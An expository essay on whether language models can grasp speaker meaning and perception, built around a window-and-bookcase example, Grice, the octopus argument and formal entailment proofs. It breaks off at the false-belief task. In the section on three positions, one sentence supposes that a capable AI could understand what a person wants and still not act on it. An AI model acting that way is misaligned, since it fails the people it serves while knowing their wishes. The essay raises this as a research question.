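# Can AI Systems Trained on Human Data Understand What People Mean and Perceive?

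## What it means to understand what someone means or perceives

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text, mainly by training on text that people have written. Many newer ones also learn from pictures, recorded sound and people's ratings of their answers. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether this training can give a program a working model of what people intend and perceive, or only a skill at continuing their words.

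An example helps separate the parts of the question. A visitor sitting beside an open window says, "It's cold in here." His host is across the room, where a tall bookcase blocks her view of the window, so she doesn't know it is open. Literally, the visitor is saying only that it is cold. He probably wants someone to make it warmer, and the obvious way is to shut the window. The host may turn on the heating instead, which is a sensible response to his wish, given what she can see.

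Anyone trying to follow this scene, such as another guest or an AI system with a ceiling camera, has to work out what the sentence says, what the visitor hopes will happen, and what each person can see from their chair. An observer can get one of these right and the others wrong.

### What a speaker means

The standard distinction between what words mean and what speakers mean by them comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice. Sentence meaning is what a sentence means apart from any particular use. Speaker meaning is what a person means by uttering it on a particular occasion. "It's cold in here" has the same sentence meaning in a living room and in a wine cellar, but the cellar's owner may mean it as a boast.

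Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, analysed speaker meaning in terms of intentions. The speaker intends the utterance to have some effect on an audience, such as a belief or an action, intends the audience to recognise that intention, and intends this recognition to help produce the effect. Grice argued for the last condition with two cases. If someone shows Mr X a photograph of another man being too familiar with Mrs X, Mr X will become suspicious whatever he thinks the person showing it intends, just as he would if he found the photograph by accident. A drawing of the same scene will make him suspicious only if he takes it as an attempt to tell him something and not as a doodle. Grice held that the person showing the picture means something by the drawing but not by the photograph. In the living room, an involuntary shiver is like the photograph, and a remark that asks for help is like the drawing.

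Grice did not suppose that speakers go through all this consciously, and he said he did not want to fill ordinary talk with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". His definition states what must be true for someone to mean something, and leaves open how a listener, human or machine, works out what they mean.

Grice's best-known idea is conversational implicature, which is roughly what a listener can work out from the way a person says something, beyond what the words mean. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), someone who hears "Could you close the door?" usually closes the door rather than answering "Yes." Grice explained such inferences by a Cooperative Principle: people expect each other's contributions to suit the purpose of the conversation, and so to be relevant, truthful and informative enough. The host can already feel the cold,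 so the visitor is telling her almost nothing new. She can reason that he presumably has some purpose in speaking, and so wants her to do something about the cold. One test for an implicature is whether the speaker can cancel it without self-contradiction. If the visitor says "It's cold in here, but don't get up, I like it," he withdraws the request but still says that the room is cold.

A remark like this can be a statement and a request at once. The psychologist Herbert Clark discussed the example "This soup needs salt", which a diner may use both to assert something about the soup and to ask for the salt. He treated these as two parts of what the speaker means on that occasion, not two meanings of the sentence. *Implicature*, a University of Edinburgh course page on pragmatics, has an example very close to the window case. A speaker says that she is cold, which in the right context is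 a request to close the window.

Grice, however, held that if a speaker intends to get someone to act simply by giving them information, the action is not part of what the speaker means. So if the visitor only wants to let the host know about the cold, and expects that the information alone will lead her to look for its cause, then he hopes she will shut the window but does not mean that she should, at least in Grice's strict sense. For most practical purposes, a listener cares about both what the speaker means and what he hopes will happen. The broader term "communicative intent" covers both, since it refers to what a speaker is trying to get across or bring about by an utterance.

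The bookcase matters here too. If the visitor thinks the host can see the window, he may well be asking her to shut it. If he realises she can't see it, he is more likely asking her to do something about the cold, because he can hardly expect her to work out from four words about the temperature that he wants the window shut. To guess well what he intends, we therefore need to consider both what she can see and what he thinks she can see.

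### What a person perceives

A perceptual state is what a person sees, hears or otherwise senses at a given moment, and how it appears to them. People can ask very different kinds of questions about such states, and these are easy to confuse.

Perceptual access concerns which facts a person can perceive from where they are. For example, the visitor can see the window, but the host cannot. Perceptual access depends on conditions such as walls, light and distance, and an outsider can check what the host can see by sitting in the host's chair.

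Appearance structure is the pattern of similarities and differences among sensations. Orange looks closer to red than to blue. A cool draught feels more like a cold draught than like the heat of a radiator. Researchers can map these patterns by asking people how similar two sensations are, so here too they can compare a machine's answers with people's.

Understanding someone can also mean knowing what their experience is like, in this case how the cold on the visitor's neck feels to him. Most of the evidence about AI systems does not test this. *Machine understanding*, by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, points out that there is no widely accepted account of subjective experience or of how to measure it. The paper takes seriously the idea that some understanding of other people depends on subjective experience. Perhaps nobody can truly understand a grieving person without some experience of what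 grief is like. If so, a system could be right every time about who can see which window and how people would rank draughts, and still lack some understanding of them. But the paper also suggests that experience may be a cause of understanding and not a part of it. Having loved might be the only way to build an accurate internal model of love, even if the understanding consists in the model.

### How a language model learns

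*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains how these models work. The program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token becomes a list of numbers called a vector, and the model passes the vectors through many layers. In these layers, a mechanism called attention adjusts each vector based on earlier text, so the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came before it. The numbers the network computes along the way are called its hidden states. At the end, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

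Training compares those probabilities with what the writer actually wrote. Suppose a novel contains the line "'It's cold in here,' he said, and she got up and closed the window." The model receives everything up to "closed the" and might give "window" a probability of 0.4. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that number:

loss = −ln p(actual next token)

The loss is about 0.9 for a probability of 0.4 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's billions of parameters in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text, and nobody has to label the visitor's line as a request.

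Developers then train the model further. In instruction tuning, they use examples of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, human raters judge the model's outputs, and training makes the ones they prefer more likely. Reasoning models are also trained to produce intermediate tokens before the answer, which improves their results on various tasks that involve logic. These later stages train the model to do more than predict what a writer would have put next. A model trained only to predict the next token might well continue "It's cold in here" with another line of dialogue, since that is what follows it in novels. After training on ratings, a model is more likely to suggest shutting a window, because raters tend to prefer help.

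These stages use what can be called human-facing data, meaning text, images, sound, dialogue and ratings made by or for people. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that model's training data contained more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The sources include Common Crawl (a large public collection of web pages), interactions with products such as ChatGPT, subject to users' privacy settings, examples of office work that experienced professionals helped to create, and synthetic data generated by earlier OpenAI models. Synthetic data fits the label less well. It can raise a system's performance, as Chen and colleagues note, but it weakens the causal link between the system and the things in the world that the data is about.

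Several current models learn from images and sound as well as text, but they differ in what they get from the sound. OpenAI used its audio and video partly as transcripts and captions, and a transcript of the visitor's remark would leave out the chattering teeth. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists only text and images as inputs. Google pre-trained its Gemma 4 models on images, video, speech and other audio, alongside web documents and code. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* lists text, images, audio and video as both training data and inputs. None of these lists includes temperature or touch, so such models can learn about cold only from what people have written, said and shown about it.

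### Four criteria

People disagree about whether machines understand partly because they use the word "understand" to mean different things. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP contains a table of past measurements. EQUATION ignores air resistance and computes d = ½gt², where d is the distance, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the time. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. People who think understanding consists in performance will say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better, while those who treat performance as evidence of what is going on inside will favour EQUATION, because it contains the actual relation between time and distance. This difference eventually affects behaviour too, because LOOK-UP fails when given a time that is not in its table.

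With this in mind, one can ask four things of a system that supposedly understands a person's mental state, in increasing order of difficulty:

1. The system predicts behaviour that depends on the mental state.
2. The system carries information about that mental state internally.
3. That information causes the system's outputs.
4. The system acts on the information appropriately.

An AI system given a written description of the living room passes as a predictor if it predicts that the host will go to the radiator, and that she will go to the window instead if the description gives her a clear view of it. Tests of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and perceptions to others, mostly measure this kind of prediction. One right answer proves little, because a system that had merely learned to associate "cold" with "closes the window" would do well on many stories and fail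 on the one with the bookcase.

Researchers can train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the system's hidden states alone whether the host can see the window. If the probe succeeds on new stories, the hidden states contain that information, but the model might not use it. Chen and colleagues compare this to a person whose brain encodes something corresponding to Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies the law. Most people would hesitate to say that this person understands it. Researchers can therefore also test whether the information affects the model's forecast. They add a chosen direction to the hidden states, a technique called steering, so that the model represents the window as visible to the host, and then check whether the forecast changes from the radiator to the window.

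Acting appropriately takes more than knowing what the visitor wants, because other people's wishes and the state of the house also matter. Suppose the system controls the heating and the windows. When the visitor speaks, it might shut the window, tell the host that the window is open, or ask what to do. It would be inappropriate to announce that the room is at 16 degrees, or to shut the window without a word if the host had opened it ten minutes earlier to let out smoke.

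The four do not form a strict hierarchy. On what Chen and colleagues call an ability-based account, understanding consists of what a system can do, so someone who holds that view can ignore the hidden states. A system could also carry information about the host's view of the window without using it in its predictions.

### "It only predicts words"

Training a language model to predict words does not rule out that it understands what people mean. People often dismiss the whole question by saying that a model only predicts words, which is a fair description of the training objective if one leaves out the later training on ratings and tasks. Keller and Eisenmann quote the researcher David Leslie, who says that models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings" according to how often the strings occur together, and so lack basic capacities for meaning. They reply that a simple objective does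 not imply simple processing. Evolution's objectives, survival and reproduction, are very simple, yet they have produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds.

The training loss depends only on the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. In the line "She couldn't see the open window, so she got up and turned on the heating", a model could give "heating" a high probability because it represents what the woman can and cannot see, or because "heating" often follows "turned on the". Both would lower the loss, so the loss alone is not enough to tell which explanation is true of a given model. Finding out requires varying the story, probing the model's hidden states and intervening on them.

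The comparison with evolution shows that complicated abilities can grow out of a simple objective, but not that any particular ability has done so in any particular model. Keller and Eisenmann add that cognitive capacities come in degrees, even among people, so failure on one kind of story is weak evidence that the capacity is completely absent. The same reasoning applies to success on one kind of story, which is weak evidence that the capacity is fully present.

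### Three positions

Some people hold that a system cannot learn meaning from form (sequences of words) alone. The best-known argument for this is a thought experiment about an octopus that listens in on people's messages.

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton sets out a related argument that language models lack real linguistic competence because such competence requires communicative intentions, which they don't have. Leighton grants that models have no such intentions but denies that competence requires them. A two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie communicates what they want, yet it is implausible that the child has the layered intentions Grice described. The argument is also hard to apply to the living room example, because it is about speakers and the host is a listener. She has to recognise the visitor's intention, and whether a system can do that is a separate question from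 whether it means anything by the sentences it produces. A defender of the argument could answer that recognising the intention behind words requires first grasping the words, which leads back to the claim about form.

Others hold that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words. On this view, a system that has learned how "cold", "draught", "window" and "shut" relate to one another has learned a good part of what those words mean, even if it has never felt cold or seen a window.

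Some people, particularly those who work on AI safety, expect AI systems to understand what humans mean as they become more generally capable, whether or not anyone aims for this. They regard acting on that understanding as a separate matter, since a system might work out that a visitor wants the window closed and still leave it open.

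## Arguments and proofs about what can be learned from text

The octopus thought experiment comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a 2020 paper by Bender and Koller. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and type messages to each other over an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is extremely good at statistics, and in time it can predict B's reply to almost anything A writes. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

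The octopus manages small talk, because a chatty message needs only a coherent reply. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends the building instructions and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or rope are, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote in response to similar messages. This satisfies A, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Finally, an angry bear chases A, and she asks B how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, and A would discover the deception if she survived.

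### The premises

The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke, and those intents are about things outside language.
2. A language model trains only on form, such as the characters on a page.
3. Form alone does not carry enough signal for a learner to work out how form relates to intent.

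Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i an intent, and understanding as getting from e to i. For example, the intent of "Open the window!" concerns a real window in a world that speaker and listener share. They argue that conventional meaning, their term for something close to sentence meaning, cannot be learned from form alone either.

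The third premise draws on an older problem, known as the symbol grounding problem. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how someone who knows no Chinese could learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese, since every definition leads to more symbols the learner can't read. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) summarises Harnad's answer, which is that symbols need to be grounded from the bottom up in sensory input.

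Bender and Koller add two narrower cases. In the first, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never sees a program's inputs and outputs. It is then asked to run a program. In the second, a model trains on English text and, separately, on many photographs, with nothing to connect the two. It is then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that these tests are ridiculous and patently unfair, but they are interested in the reason, which is that the training data leaves out what the learner would need.

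They also point out that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and that toddlers learn words better when they and an adult are attending to the same thing. *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions* (Beuls and Van Eecke, 2024) describes how the situation helps. A small child hears "bear-gone" as a stuffed bear disappears from view and guesses that the sounds are about the disappearance. When the child hears "ball-gone" as a ball disappears, the child can work out which parts refer to the bear, the ball and the disappearance. The child doesn't know any words yet, so has to guess the speaker's intent from the situation.

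Even so, a child who shares the speaker's situation has to guess what the speaker intends and correct the guess later. Beuls and Van Eecke describe a Flemish two-year-old who heard adults say "goed weekend" ("good weekend") when leaving the day-care centre, and then started saying it at home before fetching a toy from another room. The toddler had understood that the phrase was a farewell, but not that it referred to the weekend. A text-only learner also has to guess, and the disagreement is about how good its guesses can become.

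The second premise no longer fits many leading systems, because their developers also train them on images, sound and human ratings. Bender and Koller say that a learner with such data could conceivably learn meaning, to the extent that the data represents people's intents. Their argument therefore concerns training on text alone, which is still a large part of how developers build these systems.

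Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would eventually reveal that it didn't understand. When they gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it produced the reply, "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot would probably give sensible advice, if only because people have written so much about bears. Bender and Koller answer the point about quantity by saying that people constantly come up with new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. That follows only if the octopus must either learn meaning or memorise pairs. A learner that picks up general patterns can answer messages it has never seen, just as someone who has learned to add can add two new numbers. So the prediction of failure is weaker than the rest of the argument, and someone could give it up and still hold that the octopus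 doesn't know what a coconut is.

### Which premise the replies deny

*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) objects that, on Bender and Koller's account, a system that handles only forms fails to understand by definition. This seems a little unfair. Defining meaning as a relation between words and intents leaves open whether words carry evidence about intents. A system might learn about intents from words, as a detective learns about a burglar from footprints. To reach their conclusion, Bender and Koller also need the claim that form carries too little information about intents.

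*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that critics of language models wrongly treat "understanding" as one thing. Text is obviously enough if the word means knowing how language is structured, but a system obviously also needs motor skills if it means being able to act in the world. The paper also points out that the octopus in the story, which joins a conversation because it is lonely, must already have some concept of communication and some desire for it, which a statistical learner would not have.

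Others deny that meaning has to connect language to something outside it. According to Xie and Alanwar, Piantadosi and Hill start from conceptual-role semantics, the theory that meaning arises from how a system's internal states relate to one another. The theory is convincing for a word like "uncle", since someone who knows how "uncle" relates to "brother", "parent" and "child" seems to know nearly all there is to know about it. It is harder to apply to "cold", because a network of relations might fit more than one set of things, and swapping "hot" and "cold" everywhere would leave some of the relations intact. But to keep the other relations intact, the swap would also have to cover ice, kettles, sunburn and fridges, and the more such connections text records, the fewer swaps remain possible. How closely text-trained models match people's judgements about colours and other sensations is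 an empirical question.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that words must connect to things in the world. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, they argue that language models can meet the conditions for referential grounding without having a body. On this view, a learner's word "coconut" can refer to coconuts even if the learner has never had sensory contact with one. People's use of words makes this plausible. In an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, a speaker who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms by "elm", because the community includes experts who can tell. But that speaker still couldn't pick out the elm in a park, and the octopus couldn't pick out the coconut. Reference might therefore be easier to acquire than the ability to recognise things.

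Xie and Alanwar compare language to a shared codebook. Words are like index numbers, text records how the entries relate, and the entries' contents are in the person receiving the message. So a model can recover the codebook's structure from text, but it has to infer the contents from neighbouring entries.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that a model's outputs could have literal meanings only if the model had certain kinds of intentions, which it cannot plausibly have. The paper also rejects the reply that models can borrow their meanings by deferring to human usage. Leighton's reply, in the last section, grants that models lack communicative intentions. A bolder reply is that there is no good reason to think they lack them. On this view, separating humans from models by their communicative intentions relies on strong Gricean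 assumptions about what goes on in human speakers. Those assumptions are empirically untenable, and the contrast disappears if we lower the standard to what ordinary speakers meet and compare the architectures of humans and models fairly. This removes one reason for treating people and models differently, but does not by itself show that any model has intentions. It also leaves open what a listener can learn from text, which is the subject of the octopus argument.

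Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, suggests approaching the same dispute by asking whether models meet the conditions that theories of linguistic content set for words. Philosophers have usually asked whether models meet the conditions that theories of mental content set for thoughts. Under Grindrod's approach, a defender of models need not first show that models have thoughts.

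In *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, Lupyan and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attack on the claim that form carries too little signal. They see a vocabulary as a set of abstractions that many generations of people have discovered. Hardly anyone could invent number words, but children learn them easily, and people without them struggle to represent exact quantities. They argue that a system that becomes very good at predicting text learns a compressed model of the world as people experience it, including how things look and what causes what. If they are right, Harnad's dictionary is a poor analogy, because the world's text contains more than definitions. It also includes recipes, repair manuals, quarrels and eyewitness reports, all shaped by the world that people were writing about.

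Lupyan and colleagues' evidence about other minds bears most directly on intent. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have difficulty with theory of mind, while adults who lose language after a stroke show no pronounced deficits in it. Lupyan and colleagues take this to suggest that language helps people develop theory of mind, since we learn what others are thinking mainly from what they tell us. The children have eyes, bodies and families, so perception and company don't seem to be enough. But the result does not show that language would be enough without them. Lupyan and colleagues say the direct test would compare systems trained on language with systems trained only on non-linguistic data, and they predict that the systems trained without language would struggle with theory of mind.

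*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers another reason to think that text reflects the world. It reports that a simple linear transformation can bring a text model's vectors close to those of a separately trained vision model. This suggests that the octopus has learned something like a map of the islands. But reading the map requires finding the transformation, and researchers usually do that with matched pairs of words and pictures, which the octopus never gets.

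### What assertions can teach

These replies claim that text carries a lot of information about meaning, but they don't measure how much. Programming languages are simple enough for researchers to prove what can be learned from code. Bender and Koller noted that real Java code contains unit tests, in which programmers state what a piece of code should produce. A reader can learn something about what the equals sign does from a line such as "x = 3; assert x == 3". They accepted that a learner could pick up meaning this way, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret such tests, and they counted this as partial grounding.

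*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines how much an ideal learner could learn about meaning from assertions. The learner can consult an oracle, which always correctly reports whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. It must turn each expression into a representation after a finite number of queries. A second program, which can't consult the oracle, then receives two representations and a context and must decide whether the expressions have the same value in that context. If the second program can always do this correctly, the learner has "emulated" the language's meanings.

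Emulation is possible whenever each expression has the same value everywhere it can occur, a property that Merrill and colleagues call strong transparency. In simple arithmetic, for example, "2+6" is 8 wherever it appears. The learner checks possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one that equals the target expression, then represents the expression by that string's position in the order. "2+2" and "4" lead to the same string, so they receive the same number.

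The method fails when values depend on context, and Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of tiny languages in which no other method works either. Each language contains a symbol M with a fixed value, possibly infinite, that the learner doesn't know. A program checks whether a number n is less than M, and the learner can ask whether the result is the same as "True". If M is infinite, the answer is "yes" for every n. Suppose the learner asks about various values of n up to 1,000 and the answer is always "yes". Those answers fit an infinite M, but they also fit M = 1,001, for which the check is false once n reaches 1,001. However many questions the learner asks, some finite M fits all the answers so far but gives a different answer from an infinite M for some larger n.

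The theorem gives some support to the premise that form carries too little signal, but it requires the learner to be right in every context, however large, without a single mistake. Merrill and colleagues point out that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find M quickly by repeatedly halving the range. A person who runs these programs and watches the results is in the same position as the learner after any finite number of runs, so the obstacle seems to be the finite evidence as much as the restriction to text. Merrill and colleagues don't claim to have proved anything about natural languages, but they expect a similar result to hold there because people use words like "it" and "that", whose reference changes with context. They add that the theorem would still apply even if the oracle answered questions about speakers' intents.

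### Entailment from cooperative speakers

A year later, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) published a positive result in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. They proved that, under certain assumptions, anyone who knows the probabilities of texts can work out which sentences entail which, without any access to the world. A sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true in every situation in which x is true, so "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat".

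They start by assuming that people write for a purpose. After "I have two cats", a speaker is unlikely to add "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or "I have a cat", which is redundant. "One is orange" is a good continuation. What people leave out therefore reveals something about what their sentences mean.

To make this exact, Merrill and colleagues define a Gricean speaker, named after the philosopher whose Cooperative Principle appeared in the last section. A speaker with beliefs w produces a text z with probability

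p(z | w) ∝ exp(α I(z; w) − c(z))

Here I(z; w) is the information that the text gives a listener about w, c(z) is the cost of producing it (its length, for example), and α says how much the speaker cares about being informative. The listener takes everything in the first time, so a sentence that follows from what the speaker has already said carries no information. Let $ mark the end of a text. Then the theorem states that x entails y if and only if

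p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

The left side compares how often speakers who have said x go on to say y with how often they stop. The right side compares how often speakers who have said y repeat it with how often they stop. If x entails y, saying y after x adds no information, and neither does repeating y. Both informational terms are therefore zero, so only the costs remain and each ratio equals exp(c($) − c(y)).

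Suppose that for every 1,000 people who stop after "I have two cats", one goes on to say "I have a cat", and that for every 1,000 who stop after "I have a cat", one repeats it. Both ratios are 0.001, so by the formula the first sentence entails the second. Now suppose that for every 1,000 people who stop after "I have two cats", 200 go on to say "One is orange", and that for every 1,000 who stop after "One is orange", one repeats it. The ratios are 0.2 and 0.001, so the formula gives no entailment.

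The proof assumes a model that has learned the probabilities perfectly. Merrill and colleagues estimated how much text it would take to get good enough probabilities by counting. For four-word sentences, it would take about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly the size of the data used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020. For ten-word sentences, it would take about 10¹⁷, ten million times as much. A neural network might avoid this problem because it can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen. But the formula depends on how often people say the same sentence twice in a row, which is so rare that a model can get it badly wrong with almost no effect on its training loss. In the researchers' own experiment, which used an artificial language with three possible worlds and seven utterances, simple models separated entailed from non-entailed pairs better than chance.

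A later erratum acknowledges an error in one direction of the theorem. The two ratios can also match when y nearly contradicts x, so a rare pair of nearly contradictory sentences can pass as an entailment.

An uncooperative speaker who writes sentences at random, without caring whether they are true or fit together, breaks the link between probability and meaning, but a consistent liar doesn't. Someone who falsely says he has two cats will avoid saying that he has none, and he won't bother to add that he has a cat. His text fits the formula for the world he is pretending to live in, so a model can still learn from it which sentences entail which, though not what he believes.

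The formula also fails in a more ordinary case, when speakers repeat themselves, as people often do for good reason. Merrill and colleagues prove a more general theorem that some way of recovering entailment from text probabilities exists as long as meaning influences what speakers write at all. But the proof does not provide the method or guarantee that any computer could carry it out.

### The test on real models

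Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the formula on actual language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, with sentence pairs that crowd workers had written for entailment tests. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a score:

score = log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$)

For Gricean speakers, entailed pairs should score about zero, and most other pairs should score higher. The researchers measured how well the score separated entailed pairs from the rest, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

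The score separated entailed sentences from the others well above chance, though far from perfectly, and generally better than a baseline that used only sentence length. But entailed sentences got higher scores, the reverse of what the formula predicted. Models that were better at predicting text usually did better on this reversed test, and one model improved during training, with a sharp rise after about a billion tokens. Sentences that depend on "and" and "or" were an exception and followed the original formula.

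To find out why, the researchers took runs of six sentences from books, news, reviews and other sources and checked whether the first five entailed the sixth. This happened in 0.24% of the Wikipedia samples and 1.88% of those from one news collection. Both rates are far higher than a rough calculation predicts for a Gricean speaker, who would do it at most about once in 100,000 times. Most of the entailed sentences were repetitions, summaries or conclusions. For example, one reviewer, annoyed about the fruit in a beer, wrote that it contained a lemon and added, "Not an orange- a lemon."

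People may repeat themselves in case the listener missed something. The researchers added this to the theory and derived a new formula, but the corrected score was still reversed. They found an account based on explanation more promising. If a long explanation makes a conclusion easier to take in, then stating the conclusion takes less effort after the explanation than on its own, so people will often say things that already follow from what they have said. This could produce the reversal, but it does not yet explain why "and" and "or" behave differently. The reversal might also come from errors in the models' probability estimates.

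This is evidence that next-word prediction leads models to pick up relations between sentence meanings. It does not show that the 2022 formula accurately describes human writing, and someone had to compare the scores with human labels to find out whether higher or lower scores indicate entailment. A learner without labels would have the information but not know how to interpret it, which is close to what Bender and Koller say about the octopus. Knowing what a sentence entails is also far from knowing what the speaker intends. A system could know everything that "It's cold in here" entails and still not realise that the visitor wants someone to do something about it.

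### Intent as a hidden cause of text

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that predicting text can lead a model to infer the writer's goals and beliefs. The training data doesn't include these, but they affect what people write, so a model that infers them from the earlier part of a text can better predict the rest. Andreas claims that models represent intentional communication only "in a specific, narrow sense", and calls the models of 2022 error-prone.

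Let z stand for the speaker's intent. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P(next | context) = Σ P(next | z, context) × P(z | context)

where the sum runs over all the intents the speaker might have. Merrill and colleagues use the same idea in their 2022 proof, where the probability of a text is an average over all the belief states that might lie behind it.

Take the question "Can you open the window?" In a smoky kitchen it is most likely a request. When a physiotherapist puts it to a patient with an injured wrist, it is more likely to be about ability. Suppose the reply "Done" has probability 0.3 if the question is a request and 0.01 if it asks about ability. If the context makes a request 90% likely, the probability of "Done" is

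0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.271

If a request is only 20% likely, it is

0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.068

A model that ignores the difference predicts less accurately. Suppose the two contexts are equally common and the model always gives "Done" the average probability, about 0.17. Its average loss in predicting whether the reply is "Done" is then about 0.04 higher than that of a model that gives 0.271 in the kitchen and 0.068 in the clinic. That difference is small, but similar differences arise across an enormous number of requests, questions, hints and jokes in training, so training to predict text favors models that are sensitive to intent.

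This counts against the premise that form carries too little signal, at least for intents that affect what people go on to write. A text-only learner cannot detect intents that leave no trace in any text, because they make no difference to the loss. If everyone who wanted a window shut simply shut it, and nobody wrote about it, a model could not learn about that wish from text.

The formula does not guarantee that a model contains a separate internal variable for intent. A model could do equally well by learning surface associations, as in the heating example in the last section. Here, it would raise the probability of "Done" after words like "smoke" and lower it after words like "wrist". We also can't tell from the final probability how it was produced, because different values can give the same result. For example, the result would also be 0.271 if the two intents were equally likely and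 "Done" had a probability of 0.54 after a request and 0.002 after a question about ability.

Training somewhat favors representing intent as a single variable, because the same intent affects many possible replies. A patient might answer the question with "Not since the operation", and someone in a kitchen might answer "It's stuck". A model that works out once whether the question is a request can use the result for all of these replies, which is simpler than having a separate rule for each. Research on models' hidden states can test whether they do this.

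### Why behaviour does not fix goals

The formula treats the possible intents as given. A learner who has only observed what people do must also decide which goals to attribute to them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't determine these goals, because people make mistakes. What someone does depends on both what they want and how well they pursue it.

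A person's goals can be described by a reward R, which gives a number to each outcome, and the way they turn goals into actions can be called a planner. A rational planner picks the action with the highest reward, and an anti-rational planner picks the one with the lowest. Suppose a visitor shuts a window to keep a room warm. He may be rational and value a warm room at 1 and a cold one at −1. Or he may be anti-rational and have the opposite reward, −R, which values a warm room at −1 and a cold one at 1. He shuts the window in both cases. The same holds for every choice he could face, because the action that maximises R also minimises −R, so observing more of his choices won't show which reward he has.

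Occam's razor doesn't rule out the absurd anti-rational story, at least if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Adding two minus signs turns the sensible description into the absurd one, so their lengths are almost the same. Other wrong explanations may even be shorter than the correct one. One is that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do whatever he does, so a man who locks himself out wanted to leave his keys inside. This explanation needs no theory of forgetfulness, whereas the correct one has to separate his wishes from his mistakes and describe both.

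The same difficulty arises for a system that watches the living room through a ceiling camera, and for a human guest, so it is not specific to text. People work out what others want by assuming that they mostly want things like warmth and company and are moderately good at getting them. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that such assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the observed behaviour.

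A model could learn about people's intentions from what they say. A man outside a locked door may say, "I forgot my keys," and novels, diaries and advice columns are full of people explaining what they wanted and why it went wrong. Language models train on such explanations, which a camera would not provide.

The reply fails as a proof because speaking is also behaviour. If an anti-rational man with reversed goals does exactly what a rational man would do, he also says what a rational man would say, including "I want to be warm." His words are evidence about his goals only if we assume that people usually know what they want and report it sincerely. That is another assumption about how people turn goals into actions, much like the entailment proof's assumption that speakers are cooperative.

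The reply works much better as an account of how a system could learn to interpret people the way other people do. A model trained to predict human writing has to predict what people will write about the locked-out man, and they will write that he forgot his keys. It can do this without proving that he wanted them. The text contains the assumptions that can't be inferred from behaviour, because writers apply them whenever they describe anyone's motives. A model can learn these assumptions as a pattern in what people write, and its developers can then choose to rely on them.

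Such a model would learn which goals people attribute to one another, and those attributions are sometimes wrong. People say they are fine when they aren't, and they misjudge their own motives. Training on text can correct some of these errors, since text also contains stories about guests who say they are warm enough and then put their coats on. But if nearly everyone makes the same mistake about what people want, a model trained on their writing will probably repeat it.

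## Tests of whether models infer beliefs and intentions

If a model has learned from text how people attribute beliefs and goals to one another, it should be able to predict what a character in an unfamiliar story will do. Psychologists have tested children this way since the 1980s, and researchers now give language models many of the same tests.

### The false-belief task

In the best-known item, a girl named Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, another girl, Anne, moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back and wants her marble. Where will she look for it?

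Sally will look in the basket, because she didn't see Anne move the marble. Children usually start to get this right at about age four. Younger ones tend to say "the box", where the marble actually is.

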